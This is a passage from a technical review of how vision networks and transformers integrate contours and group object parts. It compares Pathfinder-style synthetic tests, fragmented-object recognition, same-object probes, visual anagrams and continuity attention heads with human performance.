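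This affects how far the result applies to Pathfinder, where counting pairs doesn't help because the dashes are equally well aligned whichever answer is right. The contours in Doshi's displays also always have 12 elements, whereas much of the case for recurrence rested on how networks performed as curves got longer. Large feedforward networks had already solved Pathfinder, so the new result adds that a small network trained on photographs can detect contours without recurrence. It doesn't show whether recurrent networks need fewer parameters or handle longer contours better. Doshi and colleagues suggest that in the brain, lateral connections strengthen the responses to likely contour elements and later feedforward stages combine them.

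### Matching human judgements

A network that detects contours can still differ from people in which contours are easy or hard for it. To compare networks with people, the researchers showed participants 1,000 pairs of displays, each display for half a second, and asked which one in each pair contained the contour. They analyzed data from 78 of the 108 participants, excluding those whose accuracy or response pattern was far from the group's. Including everyone barely changed the results. People did well on nearly straight contours and worse as β rose from 15 to 75 degrees.

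For each pair of displays, the researchers measured how much more strongly the network's "contour present" output responded to one display than to the other. They correlated this difference with the percentage of people who got the pair right. Because people's responses are noisy, even a perfect model would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.79.

The AlexNet fine-tuned on a wide range of curvatures had a correlation of just 0.19 with people's performance, and it was better than people at finding jagged contours. Sixteen further versions were each fine-tuned on a single curvature between 0 and 30 degrees. Agreement with people peaked at 20 degrees, with a correlation of 0.77, and this version's accuracy also fell with curvature much as people's did. Networks trained on 60 or 75 degrees had negative correlations, so they tended to do better on the contours that people found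 harder.

The agreement is impressive because none of the networks was trained on human responses. The researchers searched over curvatures for the best match, but the peak stayed between about 16 and 24 degrees when they read from other layers, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. They also note that neighbouring edges in natural images often differ in orientation by about 20 degrees, which may be why human vision favours such curves.

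This preference came from the researchers' choice of fine-tuning images. AlexNet had already been trained on over a million photographs without acquiring it, so it does not follow that training on photographs produces the preference.

### Being able to integrate and doing so on photographs

AlexNet's architecture can learn to reach 94.3% accuracy, but the 68% figure, only 18 points above chance, is closer to what the network learned from photographs.

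The PinholeNet results suggest why the figure is so low. The smallest PinholeNet receptive fields can hold at most one element of a contour, yet the PinholeNets classified ImageNet photographs with 46% to 54% accuracy. AlexNet scored only about 10 percentage points higher than the worst of them. If a network can recognise most objects from small local details, training it to recognise objects does little to make it link distant details.

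But a network that scores low on Gabor displays may still use contours in photographs. The displays look very different from its training images, and Doshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly help the network represent these unfamiliar patterns. To test whether fine-tuning does this or teaches a new skill, one would have to disrupt the alignment of edges in photographs and see whether the answers of the network before fine-tuning changed.

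Fine-tuning can also produce different abilities from one run to the next. The researchers fine-tuned another feedforward network, VGG19, to judge which way two short lines were offset, then surrounded the lines with distracting shapes. People find the judgement harder with one distracting shape and easier again when several form a group. Out of eight training runs, one failed to converge and about two showed the human pattern clearly. This variation makes the result a poor guide to what any particular large model does.

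The training objective may matter as much as the images. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Removing noise from a faint edge is easier if the model uses the rest of the edge, so this objective directly rewards linking. Given a display of Gabor elements with two hidden contours, a diffusion model trained only on natural images spread the aligned elements into something closer to continuous lines.

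That model is too complicated to show how it did this, so Yun and colleagues built a much simpler one whose parts they could read directly. It describes an image *x* as a sum of learned features Φ with activities *z*, and looks for the activities that minimise

*E* = ‖*x* − Φ*z*‖² / 2σ² + γ(‖λ ∘ *z*‖₁ + ½ *z*ᵀ*Mz*)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the image, given noise of size σ. Inside the brackets, the λ term penalises activity, with a separate penalty for each feature, and the matrix *M* contains the links between features. A negative entry in *M* lowers the penalty for two features being active together. The factor γ sets the weight of the bracketed terms relative to the reconstruction term. After training on greyscale natural scenes, the features resembled short oriented edges, and *M* linked edges in different places that lay along a common line.

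The model is recurrent because it computes *z* by repeated updates. The researchers found that its response to a small change in one feature breaks down into the feature itself, then the features linked to it, then the features linked to those, with inactive features blocked at every stage. This is much like serial spread, even though nobody trained the model on contours.

A network trained only on natural images can therefore learn the linking rule that Pathfinder isolates. But the researchers chose a design that could include such links. The similarity between its behaviour and the diffusion model's also doesn't establish that the larger model links edges the same way.

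### Naming objects from fragments

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) used stimuli closer to photographs in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They took pictures of 48 everyday objects, four from each of 12 categories such as cups, boots and sewing machines, and replaced their outlines with fragments. The fragments were short line segments that followed the outline in one set and round dots with no direction in the other. Each set had nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the fragments that fit along the outline without overlapping. With the complete outlines and the original colour pictures, that made 20 conditions.

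Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among the 12 categories, so guessing would give 8.3% accuracy. Half saw dots and half saw segments. The pictures became more complete as the session went on, so people might have learned the objects along the way. But ten new participants who saw only the fullest fragmented pictures did no better or worse.

The researchers tested 1,038 networks. For 621 of them they could translate the network's own ImageNet labels into the 12 categories, which required no further training. For all of them they also trained a linear classifier on the last layer before the output, using 120 new fragmented images at each level. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of fragments. The lines that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the people and to 528 publicly available networks give these values:

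| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a trained classifier | Networks using their own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Networks with a trained classifier do as well as people when there are few fragments, but fall behind as fragments are added. Each time the number of fragments doubles, people's accuracy rises by about 20 percentage points and these networks' by about 6. Both people and most networks do very well on the colour pictures, so unfamiliar objects can't explain the gap.

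Lonnqvist and colleagues measure contour integration by the difference in accuracy between segments and dots, which they call the "integration bias". People were much more accurate with segments (Cohen's *d* = 1.96). The networks were also more accurate with segments, both with a trained classifier (*d* = 1.55) and without one (*d* = 0.84).

### What larger training sets changed

Of the factors examined, training set size best predicted a network's accuracy on these pictures, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation with computation per image was 0.33, and the type of architecture mattered little. Among networks trained on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% accuracy and vision transformers 31.2%, so attention gave no advantage in combining distant fragments.

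Only networks trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human performance. Averaged over all conditions, the best network with a trained classifier scored 55%, compared with 59% for the average person and 73% for the best person. Integration bias also increased with training-set size (correlation 0.59). Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn contour integration from enough data, without built-in horizontal connections.

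They also tried to teach integration directly by training ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet together with fragmented copies of about 1.24 million of its photographs. The network became better at naming fragmented objects and acquired an integration bias, but got slightly worse on colour pictures. It also acquired a strong shape bias, meaning that when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, it tended to classify the image by its shape. This bias was stronger than that of a ResNet-50 trained specifically to have one.

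Unlike the comparison across networks, this experiment shows cause and effect, but it doesn't show that linking aligned edges is the cause. Networks trained on dots instead of segments also acquired the stronger shape bias, and dots have no direction to align. A preference for shape over texture also doesn't show that a network is sensitive to the arrangement of a whole object, which tests with rearranged parts examine.

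### The same mechanism, or other cues?

The effect of scale may arise because large models acquire the mechanism that the synthetic tasks isolate, linking each fragment to the one that continues it. Or large models may get better at recognising objects from incomplete evidence of any kind, and so reach similar accuracy without linking fragments.

The rise in integration bias is the main evidence that networks link fragments, but it could also occur in a network that treats every fragment separately, because a segment shows the direction of the outline at that point and a dot does not. A cluster of vertical segments beside a cluster of horizontal ones may be enough to distinguish a boot from a banana. One could test this by rotating each segment 90 degrees in place and training a new classifier on the result. The orientations would be just as informative, but neighbouring segments would no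 longer line up, so only a network that links them should do worse.

The correlation may also be partly an artefact. The researchers trained 514 of the networks themselves, some on as few as 500 images. A network that can barely recognise anything will score close to chance on both segments and dots, so its integration bias, the difference between the two scores, will be near zero. As networks improve, for whatever reason, that difference can grow.

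The effect of dataset size is also hard to separate from the effect of content. The researchers varied the number of images within the same dataset, but their own networks went no higher than ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million. Networks trained on more images used other collections, many gathered from the web, which presumably contain more drawings, logos and diagrams. Some of the improvement between 14 million and 5 billion images could come from having seen line art.

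OpenAI's GPT-4o, which takes both images and text, named the fragmented objects nearly as well as people did, without extra training. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports results for the same version of GPT-4o and two other commercial models on 51 tests, many of them designed for patients with brain damage. The models matched or beat people at naming ordinary objects. But all three scored below chance at matching shapes hidden among other contours and at matching partly covered shapes. They named single letters as well as people did, but got much worse when the letters overlapped.

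GPT-4o's failure on hidden abstract shapes weakly favours the explanation that it recognises fragmented objects from cues other than linked contours, since a model that linked contours might be expected to manage both tasks. But the hidden-contour test has only five trials, and it requires matching a shape, whereas the fragment task requires naming an object. The failure may also arise after the image has been processed, when the model has to put an unnameable shape into words, in which case the visual part of the model might link contours well. *BabyVision* (2026) suggests a problem at this later stage for newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which still missed differences in curvature and in how boundaries line up.

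Some of the same researchers are more cautious in a later paper, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026). They describe an experiment with the same numbers of people and networks, and conclude that networks integrate contours in a human-like way only at coarse scales, and that this seems to be independent of how well a network recognises objects. The 2025 paper had reported a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and ImageNet accuracy in a subset of 50 networks, and the new abstract doesn't explain the change.

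Other cues are probably the safer explanation for most of the gain in accuracy, because the gain can be explained without linking. Some sensitivity to alignment may well come with scale too. The obvious next test is to run the networks trained on billions of images, with their weights frozen, on Doshi's displays, which contain no object to recognise. The largest photograph-trained networks in Doshi's study had learned from ImageNet alone.

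## How far grouping reaches within photographed objects

A network can identify a fragmented object without linking its parts, so we need a more direct test of whether large models group distant parts of a photographed object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from the activations of two patches whether both lie on the same object, which is the same kind of judgment that Pathfinder requires, but for photographs.

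### Reading object membership from two patches

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. Each photograph fills a grid of 37 by 37 patches. The best probe took the activations *x* and *y* of two patches at one layer and computed

P(same object) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

*W*₁ and *W*₂ project the two activations into a smaller space. The probe then takes the dot product, which is large when the projections match. The constant *b* sets the threshold, and σ turns the result into a probability. The information the probe picks up is the same-object signal, which Li and colleagues call IsSameObject.

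A linear probe, σ(*w*·*x* + *w*·*y* + *b*), scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. If dog patches score 3 and sofa patches score 1, two dog patches add up to 6, two sofa patches to 2, and a mixed pair to 4. The mixed pair's total is always halfway between the totals of the two matching pairs, so no threshold can separate it from both. The quadratic probe multiplies the two scores instead. If dog patches score +1 and sofa patches score −1, both kinds of matching pair give +1 and the mixed pair gives −1.

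The quadratic probe clearly outperformed the linear one from the middle layers onwards. It also beat probes that first assigned each patch to a class or an individual object and then compared the assignments. Attention heads compare tokens through a dot product of two projections, so they could in principle use a signal in this form.

Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. These are the best accuracies, with the relative depth of the layer that gave them:

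| Model | What it learned to do in training | Best accuracy | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Match different views of one picture | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name ImageNet photographs | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match pictures with captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
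| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

DINOv2-Large removes about 64% of the errors that the constant answer would make, CLIP 38% and MAE only 14%.

### The place depends on the training objective

DINOv2-Large, CLIP, the supervised model and MAE have nearly the same architecture, with 24 layers each, but the signal was easiest to read at different depths: around layer 18 in DINOv2-Large, layer 15 in CLIP, layer 9 in the supervised model and layer 3 in MAE. Even without MAE, the peaks differ by up to 39 percentage points of relative depth, compared with 17 for the best-matching layers in Wolfram and Schein's example from language models. So a Pathfinder study's prediction of the depth at which grouping occurs could hold for one photograph-trained model and fail for another with nearly the same architecture.

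But the peaks probably exaggerate the difference. In CLIP and the supervised model, accuracy was nearly level across the layers, so the best layer barely stands out. Only DINOv2's signal emerged in the middle layers and peaked late. The training objective may therefore affect whether grouping is concentrated in particular layers. Level accuracy could also mean that the probe relies partly on colour and position, which are available from the start. CLIP also processed each photograph in separate 224-pixel crops, so its attention couldn't reach across the whole picture.

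How weak the signal is in MAE depends on the measure. In Li's comparison, a single threshold on the distance between two patches' embeddings reached 77.16%, slightly better than the probe on MAE. But Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, ranked MAE above supervised models. They placed two dots on COCO photographs, half the time on the same object and half on different objects, with the same distances between dots in both cases. A small network then used the last-layer activations at the two dots to tell the cases apart. It was right on 91.9% of trials with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on 80.7% with MAE, and on 70.6% and 72.2% with two supervised transformers. The studies differ in readout, layer, model size and photographs, so it isn't clear which of these differences reverses the ranking.

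Adeli and colleagues also changed the objective while keeping the architecture. They fine-tuned supervised models to reproduce DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches while still classifying ImageNet photographs, which raised grouping accuracy by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. A convolutional network trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer reached 86.7% accuracy, so a network can acquire the grouping signal without attention.

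Even within the DINO family, it is hard to say which layers hold object information. In DINOv3-Base, Adeli and colleagues found that patch similarities followed object outlines more closely in deeper layers. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) found object information in the queries, keys and values of many layers across the network.

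### Disturbing the signal

To test whether DINOv2-Large uses the signal, Li and colleagues disrupted it at layer 18. They took the part of the activations that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained simple classifiers to label the patches, once by object class and once by individual object, and scored the labels by average intersection over union. They also measured the model's loss on its original training objective, where higher is worse.

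| Patches with a shuffled signal | Object classes | Individual objects | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.675 |

The score for separating individual objects fell by a fifth, compared with a ninth for identifying classes, as we'd expect if the signal encodes which patches form one object. The higher training loss suggests that the signal also helps the model with its training task.

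However, Li and colleagues don't report shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the activations as a control, so some of the damage may come from shuffling itself. They also replaced each patch's signal with the average for its object, which raised the score for individual objects to 37.02%, but the averaging used the correct object outlines and so partly gave the classifier the answer. They don't claim a causal link between the signal and performance on other tasks.

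The evidence that attention uses the signal is also weak. In a test picture with two identical cars, attention weights in the middle layers correlated with the previous layer's signal at only 0.16 and 0.20. *I Walk the Line* (2026) traces the signal partly to attention heads that follow a line across the border between patches.

### How the signal fades with distance

Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking distant ones. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured what happens as the distance grows. Singal trained probes like Li's on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then tested them on same-object pairs at different distances. The following curve described the results well:

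P(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

Here *d* is the straight-line distance in patches. The first term shrinks to 37% of its value with every λ patches, while the floor *c* is the same at any distance. For an early layer of DINOv3-Large on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. The probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

Singal doesn't report *a*, but we can estimate it. If the nearest pairs are about two patches apart, *a* is (0.69 − 0.43) / e^(−2/5.5), or about 0.37. The formula then gives:

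- 3 patches apart: 0.37 × e^(−3/5.5) + 0.43 ≈ 0.21 + 0.43 = 0.64
- 15 patches apart: 0.37 × e^(−15/5.5) + 0.43 ≈ 0.02 + 0.43 = 0.45

At 15 patches, almost nothing is left of the term that depends on distance.

The probe does worse on large objects, which contain more distant pairs. On ADE20K, its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. Distance seems to account for most of this drop. In DINOv3, pairs less than 3 patches apart had a probability of 0.74 in all four size bands that Singal compared, and pairs 6 to 10 patches apart had 0.60 to 0.62. The decay appeared with three types of probe, although in DINOv3 the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across them. CLIP had a similar curve, with λ about 7.6 and *c* about 0.42. In MAE, the signal was too close to chance to measure a decay.

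Singal attributes the floor to object class. The probe was more likely to link patches from two different objects if the objects belonged to the same class, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. This gap hardly changed when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or on objects of similar size. A classifier that used only the similarity of the two activations showed smaller gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 points. So the probe may link the two ends of a bus partly because both look like parts of a bus.

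Li's test pictures provide similar evidence. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe could distinguish two identical cars, but in later layers it increasingly classified them as one object. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can distinguish identical patches only by their positions. In DINOv2-Large, a patch's position became noticeably harder to read at layer 21, which may be why the probe had more trouble telling the cars apart.

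The link between the floor and class is still tentative, because the evidence is largely that the two rise and fall together across four layers in each of two models. Interpreting the floor of 0.43 also requires knowing how often the probe links different objects at the same distance, which Singal does not report for COCO. The work is a single-author preprint and covers only one layer each of CLIP and MAE. Singal calls the decay "close to expected", because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features anyway.

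The training pairs give another reason to expect a decay. Singal balanced the number of same-object and different-object pairs, but apparently not their distances. Same-object pairs are usually closer together, so a probe that can read positions from the activations would learn to classify distant pairs as different, regardless of what the model has grouped. This would affect all three types of probe.

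Adeli and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the distances, and their results are consistent with grouping over longer distances. With DINOv3-Base, the readout made about 83 errors in 1,020 trials, 255 of which had dots far apart on the same object. Even if every error fell in that group, the readout would have linked about 172 of the 255 pairs, or 67%. The comparison with Singal's results is rough, because Adeli and colleagues read the last layer rather than an early one and their far dots may have been fewer than 15 patches apart. But it suggests that Singal's low values for distant pairs partly reflect the probe or the layer.

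The fitted range also changes with the layer. In DINOv2, λ grew from about 7 patches a quarter of the way through the network to about 16 at the output, although Singal considers the fits at intermediate layers unreliable. Grouping in a model may not stop at a single distance.

The exponential curve is consistent with two explanations. A label could spread serially, losing about 17% of its strength with each patch, or the features could vary smoothly. Singal measured straight-line distance rather than distance along the object, which leaves both explanations open. Coiled objects such as a garden hose could separate them, as coiled curves do in Pathfinder.

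### Spreading a label by similarity

People do seem to group photographed objects step by step. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, first used the two-dot trials to time 72 students. The students responded faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when they were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference. We would expect this pattern if a label spreads outwards from the first dot and stays within its object.

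The researchers then wrote a procedure that spreads a label using a transformer's last-layer features. It starts at the patch under the central dot and adds connected patches whose features are similar enough to pass a threshold. At each later step, it averages the similarity maps of all the patches in the group, lowers the threshold a little and adds more connected patches. The predicted response time is the number of steps before the group reaches the second dot, up to a limit of 20.

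With DINOv2 features, the group reached near dots on the same object in fewer steps than far ones, and people were also faster for near dots. Across all trials, the response times predicted from DINOv2 features had a rank correlation of at most 0.25 with people's actual times. The correlation was at most 0.23 for MAE features, and 0.10 and 0.12 for two convolutional networks. For dots on different objects, the procedure took longer when the dots were farther apart, but people did not.

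This shows that the features of some photograph-trained transformers are good enough to guide serial spread, but not that the transformers themselves spread anything. The researchers ran the spreading procedure on the finished features, and their rule that the group must stay connected makes distant dots take longer almost by design. Adeli's later readout has no spreading procedure, yet it also predicted the effect of distance when trained on people's response times. The effect alone therefore can't show how integration happens.

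### Objects made from the same pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers depend on how distant parts are arranged. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which show, for instance, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures and get at most one right.

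The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model classifies both pictures correctly. With nine possible animals, chance is 1 in 81, or 1.2%. As with the same-object signal, the training objective made a large difference among 86 models trained mostly on photographs. A supervised transformer scored 23.61% and SigLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2-Base scored 61.11% and ResNet-50 scored 16.67%.

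A model might instead recognise the animals from what appears at the borders between pieces. The researchers tested this with BagNets, convolutional networks whose units each cover an area at most 33 pixels across. These areas can span the borders, but BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. How a model represents position also matters. Supervised transformers that encode the relative positions of patches scored 39% to 53%, compared with 24% for the standard model.

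Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention in DINOv2-Base, one block (a repeated transformer layer) at a time. The score fell sharply when patches could attend only to others within one or two steps on the grid, most in the intermediate blocks, but barely changed when they could attend only to patches beyond that radius. The low-scoring supervised transformer depended less on distant patches.

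The two restrictions differ greatly in how much they remove, though. The model divides an image into 256 patches, and a radius of two steps lets each patch attend to only 13, counting itself. The opposite restriction removes only those 13. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 others scattered at random. "Long-range" here also means anything more than two patches away, and two patches is less than half of Singal's λ. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model combines information across a whole object.

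The difference between blocks is more convincing, because the restriction removed the same number of connections in every block. The researchers also restricted attention in all the blocks before or after a chosen point, in four sizes of DINOv2. The output summary of the image changed most when the restriction covered the intermediate blocks. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls these blocks "causally indispensable" because removing the influence of context there makes the score collapse.

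In DINOv2-Base, Li's probe did best at a relative depth of 0.82, later than these intermediate blocks. If both tests measure the same grouping, patches exchange the information in the middle of the network, and a probe can read it most easily some layers later. The layer where a probe does best would then be a poor guide to where integration happens, even within a single model.

### Which features belong to which object

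Grouping the patches correctly still leaves part of the problem unsolved. To describe a scene, a model also has to know which features go together, for example that the square is red and the circle is blue. Pathfinder doesn't test this, because its dashes differ only in position and direction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure it as

*B* = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

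where *O* lists which objects are present and *Z* is the model's representation. *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the representation, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is what remains afterwards.

The test pictures contained 18 objects drawn from combinations of six colours and six shapes. Listing the objects took 39.9 bits. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from DINOv2-Large's class token, while a probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patch tokens. Both sources were about equally good for identifying which colours and shapes were present, so the class token mainly lost information about how they were combined.

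This supports the earlier doubt about the vision transformer's poor result on Doshi's hidden contours, since the classifier in that experiment read only the class token. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the high figure for patch tokens doesn't guarantee that the model can use the information.

They also found that when a lower camera angle made objects in rendered scenes overlap more, the recoverable share of information about feature combinations fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Singal found no effect of occlusion on patch grouping after matching objects for size. Both results could be right, because the visible parts of a partly hidden object may form one group even when its shape is hard to identify.

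## Attention heads that follow outlines, from drawn shapes to photographs

Li's probe shows that a vision transformer's activations contain information about which patches form one object, but it doesn't identify the parts of the model that produce this information. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori looked for attention heads that contribute by following an outline from one patch to the next. They found candidates using drawn shapes, then scored the same heads on photographs. Their study is therefore the most direct test we have of whether heads identified on synthetic images play the same role on natural ones.

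The researchers used seven vision transformers that others had already trained: DINO, DINOv2, MAE, two versions of CLIP and two supervised models. Each has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and none was trained further on the drawn shapes.

### Intact and scrambled shapes

Tartaglini and Lepori first checked whether the same-object signal depends on continuous outlines. Each image contained two identical copies of a random blob, filled with one colour on a background of another, so a probe couldn't distinguish them by appearance. The copies were only 5 to 12 pixels apart, so distance helped little. A second set of images replaced the blobs with open curved lines 6 pixels thick.

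The researchers trained Li's quadratic probe on intact shapes and tested it on new intact shapes and on two kinds of scrambled ones. In one kind, every patch containing part of an object stayed in place but turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, the patches stayed upright but swapped places with other patches of the object. Both kinds keep the pixels and the area they cover, but break the outline. These are the accuracies at each model's best layer, with the higher of the two scrambled scores:

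| Model | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs | Intact curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised, 32-pixel patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
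| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Always giving the more common answer would be right 50.1% of the time, so scrambling the blobs removed about a quarter of DINOv2's advantage over that baseline. Continuity helps, but most of the probe's success comes from other cues, such as proximity. Some of the drop may also occur because the probe was not trained on scrambled images.

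MAE did best on blobs but was the weakest model in Li's comparison on photographs. Its training to fill in hidden patches may reward continuing an edge, and an edge between two flat colours is enough to solve the blob task. Li tested a larger MAE, so the two results aren't exactly comparable, but a high score on drawn shapes doesn't seem to predict well how much object information a probe will find in photographs.

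### Sliding a patch out of line

To find the heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori used images of a single blob and slid the contents of one patch on its outline by *t* pixels. At *t* = 0, the outline runs smoothly through the patch and its neighbours. At larger *t*, it breaks at the patch's borders. For each *t*, they recorded the highest attention from any neighbouring outline patch to the displaced patch. They repeated this for every patch on the outline and averaged the results.

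A head might attend to the patch because of its pixels or simply because it is close. As a control, the researchers therefore turned the patch by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps its pixels and position but breaks the outline. If *A*(*t*) is the attention to the upright patch and *R*(*t*) the attention to the turned one, the continuity index is

*S*(*t*) = max(1, *A*(*t*) / *R*(*t*))

Suppose a head gives the upright patch 0.24 of its attention at *t* = 0 and the turned patch 0.03. Then *S*(0) = 0.24 / 0.03 = 8. After the patch slides a few pixels, the values might be 0.05 and 0.04, which gives an index of 1.25. If the values were instead 0.02 and 0.04, the ratio would be 0.5 and the index would be 1. In a continuity head, the index peaks at *t* = 0 and falls as the patch moves in either direction.

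The ratio doesn't measure how much attention is involved. Values of 0.008 and 0.001 also give an index of 8, but a head that attended equally to all 196 patches of an image would give each one about 0.005. So a head with a high index is sensitive but not necessarily influential. Because the index has a minimum of 1, it also can't show which heads attend more when the outline is broken, and such heads could help to separate objects.

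Most continuity heads were in the first four layers. Counting from layer 0, they were concentrated in layers 1 and 2 in the supervised models, in layer 2 in DINO, and before layer 4 in the CLIP model with smaller patches. DINOv2 and MAE had them up to layers 4 and 5, and the other CLIP model had a few later ones. In two untrained models, every head outside layer 0 scored 1, so the sensitivity in later layers comes from training. High scores in layer 0 may only reflect matching pixels.

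### The same heads on photographs

The researchers used ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the objects. They measured only *S*(0), because sliding a patch would have broken the background as well as the object. For the control, they used whichever turn received more attention, which made a high score harder to get.

They then correlated the scores of each model's 144 heads between each pair of image sets. The average correlation was 0.664. At that level, the scores on one set account for about 44% of the variation in scores on the other.

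This average includes the correlation between blobs and curves, which involves no photographs. If that correlation were 0.8, the two with photographs would average about 0.60. The correlations also varied a lot, from about 0.29 to 0.86 when calculated from the reported p-values and the 144 heads. Rank correlations, which depend less on a few extreme heads, were also statistically significant for every pair.

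The evidence that the heads respond to outlines is weaker for photographs. Turning a patch from the edge of a dog's back also breaks the fur's texture and any lines in the background, so a head sensitive to any mismatch across a patch border would score high. Filled blobs have a similar problem, because a turned patch can put blob colour next to background colour. Thin curves isolate continuity better. Turning patches from inside the photographed object as well would help test what the heads detect. If these patches gave equally high scores, the heads would be detecting mismatches in general.

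Despite this ambiguity, the result is decent evidence that the same individual heads are involved in long-range integration in both drawings and photographs. Heads that respond to broken outlines in drawings tend to respond to rotated edge patches in photographs.

### Removing the heads

Tartaglini and Lepori also ablated the heads, because a high index doesn't show that a head contributes to the same-object signal. For each layer, they took the five heads with the highest index up to that layer, replaced their outputs with averages and tested the probe again. They defined selectivity as the drop in accuracy on intact shapes minus the drop on scrambled ones. For example, if accuracy fell by 6 points on intact shapes and 2 on scrambled ones, selectivity would be 4 points.

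For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of heads at each layer, with the same number of heads from each earlier layer. The continuity heads were typically more selective, "at least for 1 layer per model".

The plots show the middle half of the random results, so a set of heads with no special role would land above that range a quarter of the time. Across 12 independent layers, it would do so at least once about 97% of the time. The true figure is lower because the ablated sets overlap from layer to layer, but beating the range at one layer out of 12 still wouldn't be strong evidence. However, many models have more than five plausible continuity heads, so some random sets probably contained a few, which would hide part of the effect. The researchers call these results "somewhat preliminary".

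All the reported ablations used blobs and curves. Tartaglini and Lepori leave open how much continuity contributes when other cues are available, as they are in photographs. The heads could respond to photographed outlines but make little difference to grouping, because colour and texture already show which patches belong together. To find out, researchers could ablate the heads while running Li's probe on photographs, and compare the damage for near and distant pairs of patches on the same object. The usual doubts about ablation would also apply to this test.

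A model may need little information about continuity to classify photographs. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with a penalty on the information that attention heads pass between patches. At the highest penalty in the detailed analysis, only one of the 36 heads stayed active, and it signalled that a patch resembled others in the image. The signal grew stronger with 4, 16 and then 64 pasted copies of a patch. Models trained from two other random starting points also had an active head that appeared to respond to repetition.

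When communication between patches was penalized, the model first used it to signal that a patch was repeated, rather than that an edge continued. Without any attention, the model still reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary version. An ordinary model has no such penalty and can have heads for both, but these results give little reason to expect that removing the continuity heads would hurt classification much.

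### From neighbours to distant patches

The continuity index only measures attention between neighbouring patches, so it can't detect a head that links distant ones. In a closed outline that passes through 20 patches, the farthest pairs are 10 links apart, but five layers that pass information only between neighbours cover at most 5 links. Continuity heads in the first five layers therefore couldn't connect opposite sides of the outline by themselves, although a filled blob might offer a shorter route through its interior. These heads may provide local links that later attention extends, like the starting links in Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling construction.

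Local links can add up to long-range effects in models trained on natural video. In *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), Yang, Liu and Nie studied V-JEPA, a transformer that learns by predicting features of video. They measured how strongly tokens responded to a distant disturbance. Across layers, sets of heads with short attention distances supported stronger responses than sets with long attention distances. Removing a set of short-range heads also reduced performance more than removing the same number of heads that ranked as most important individually.

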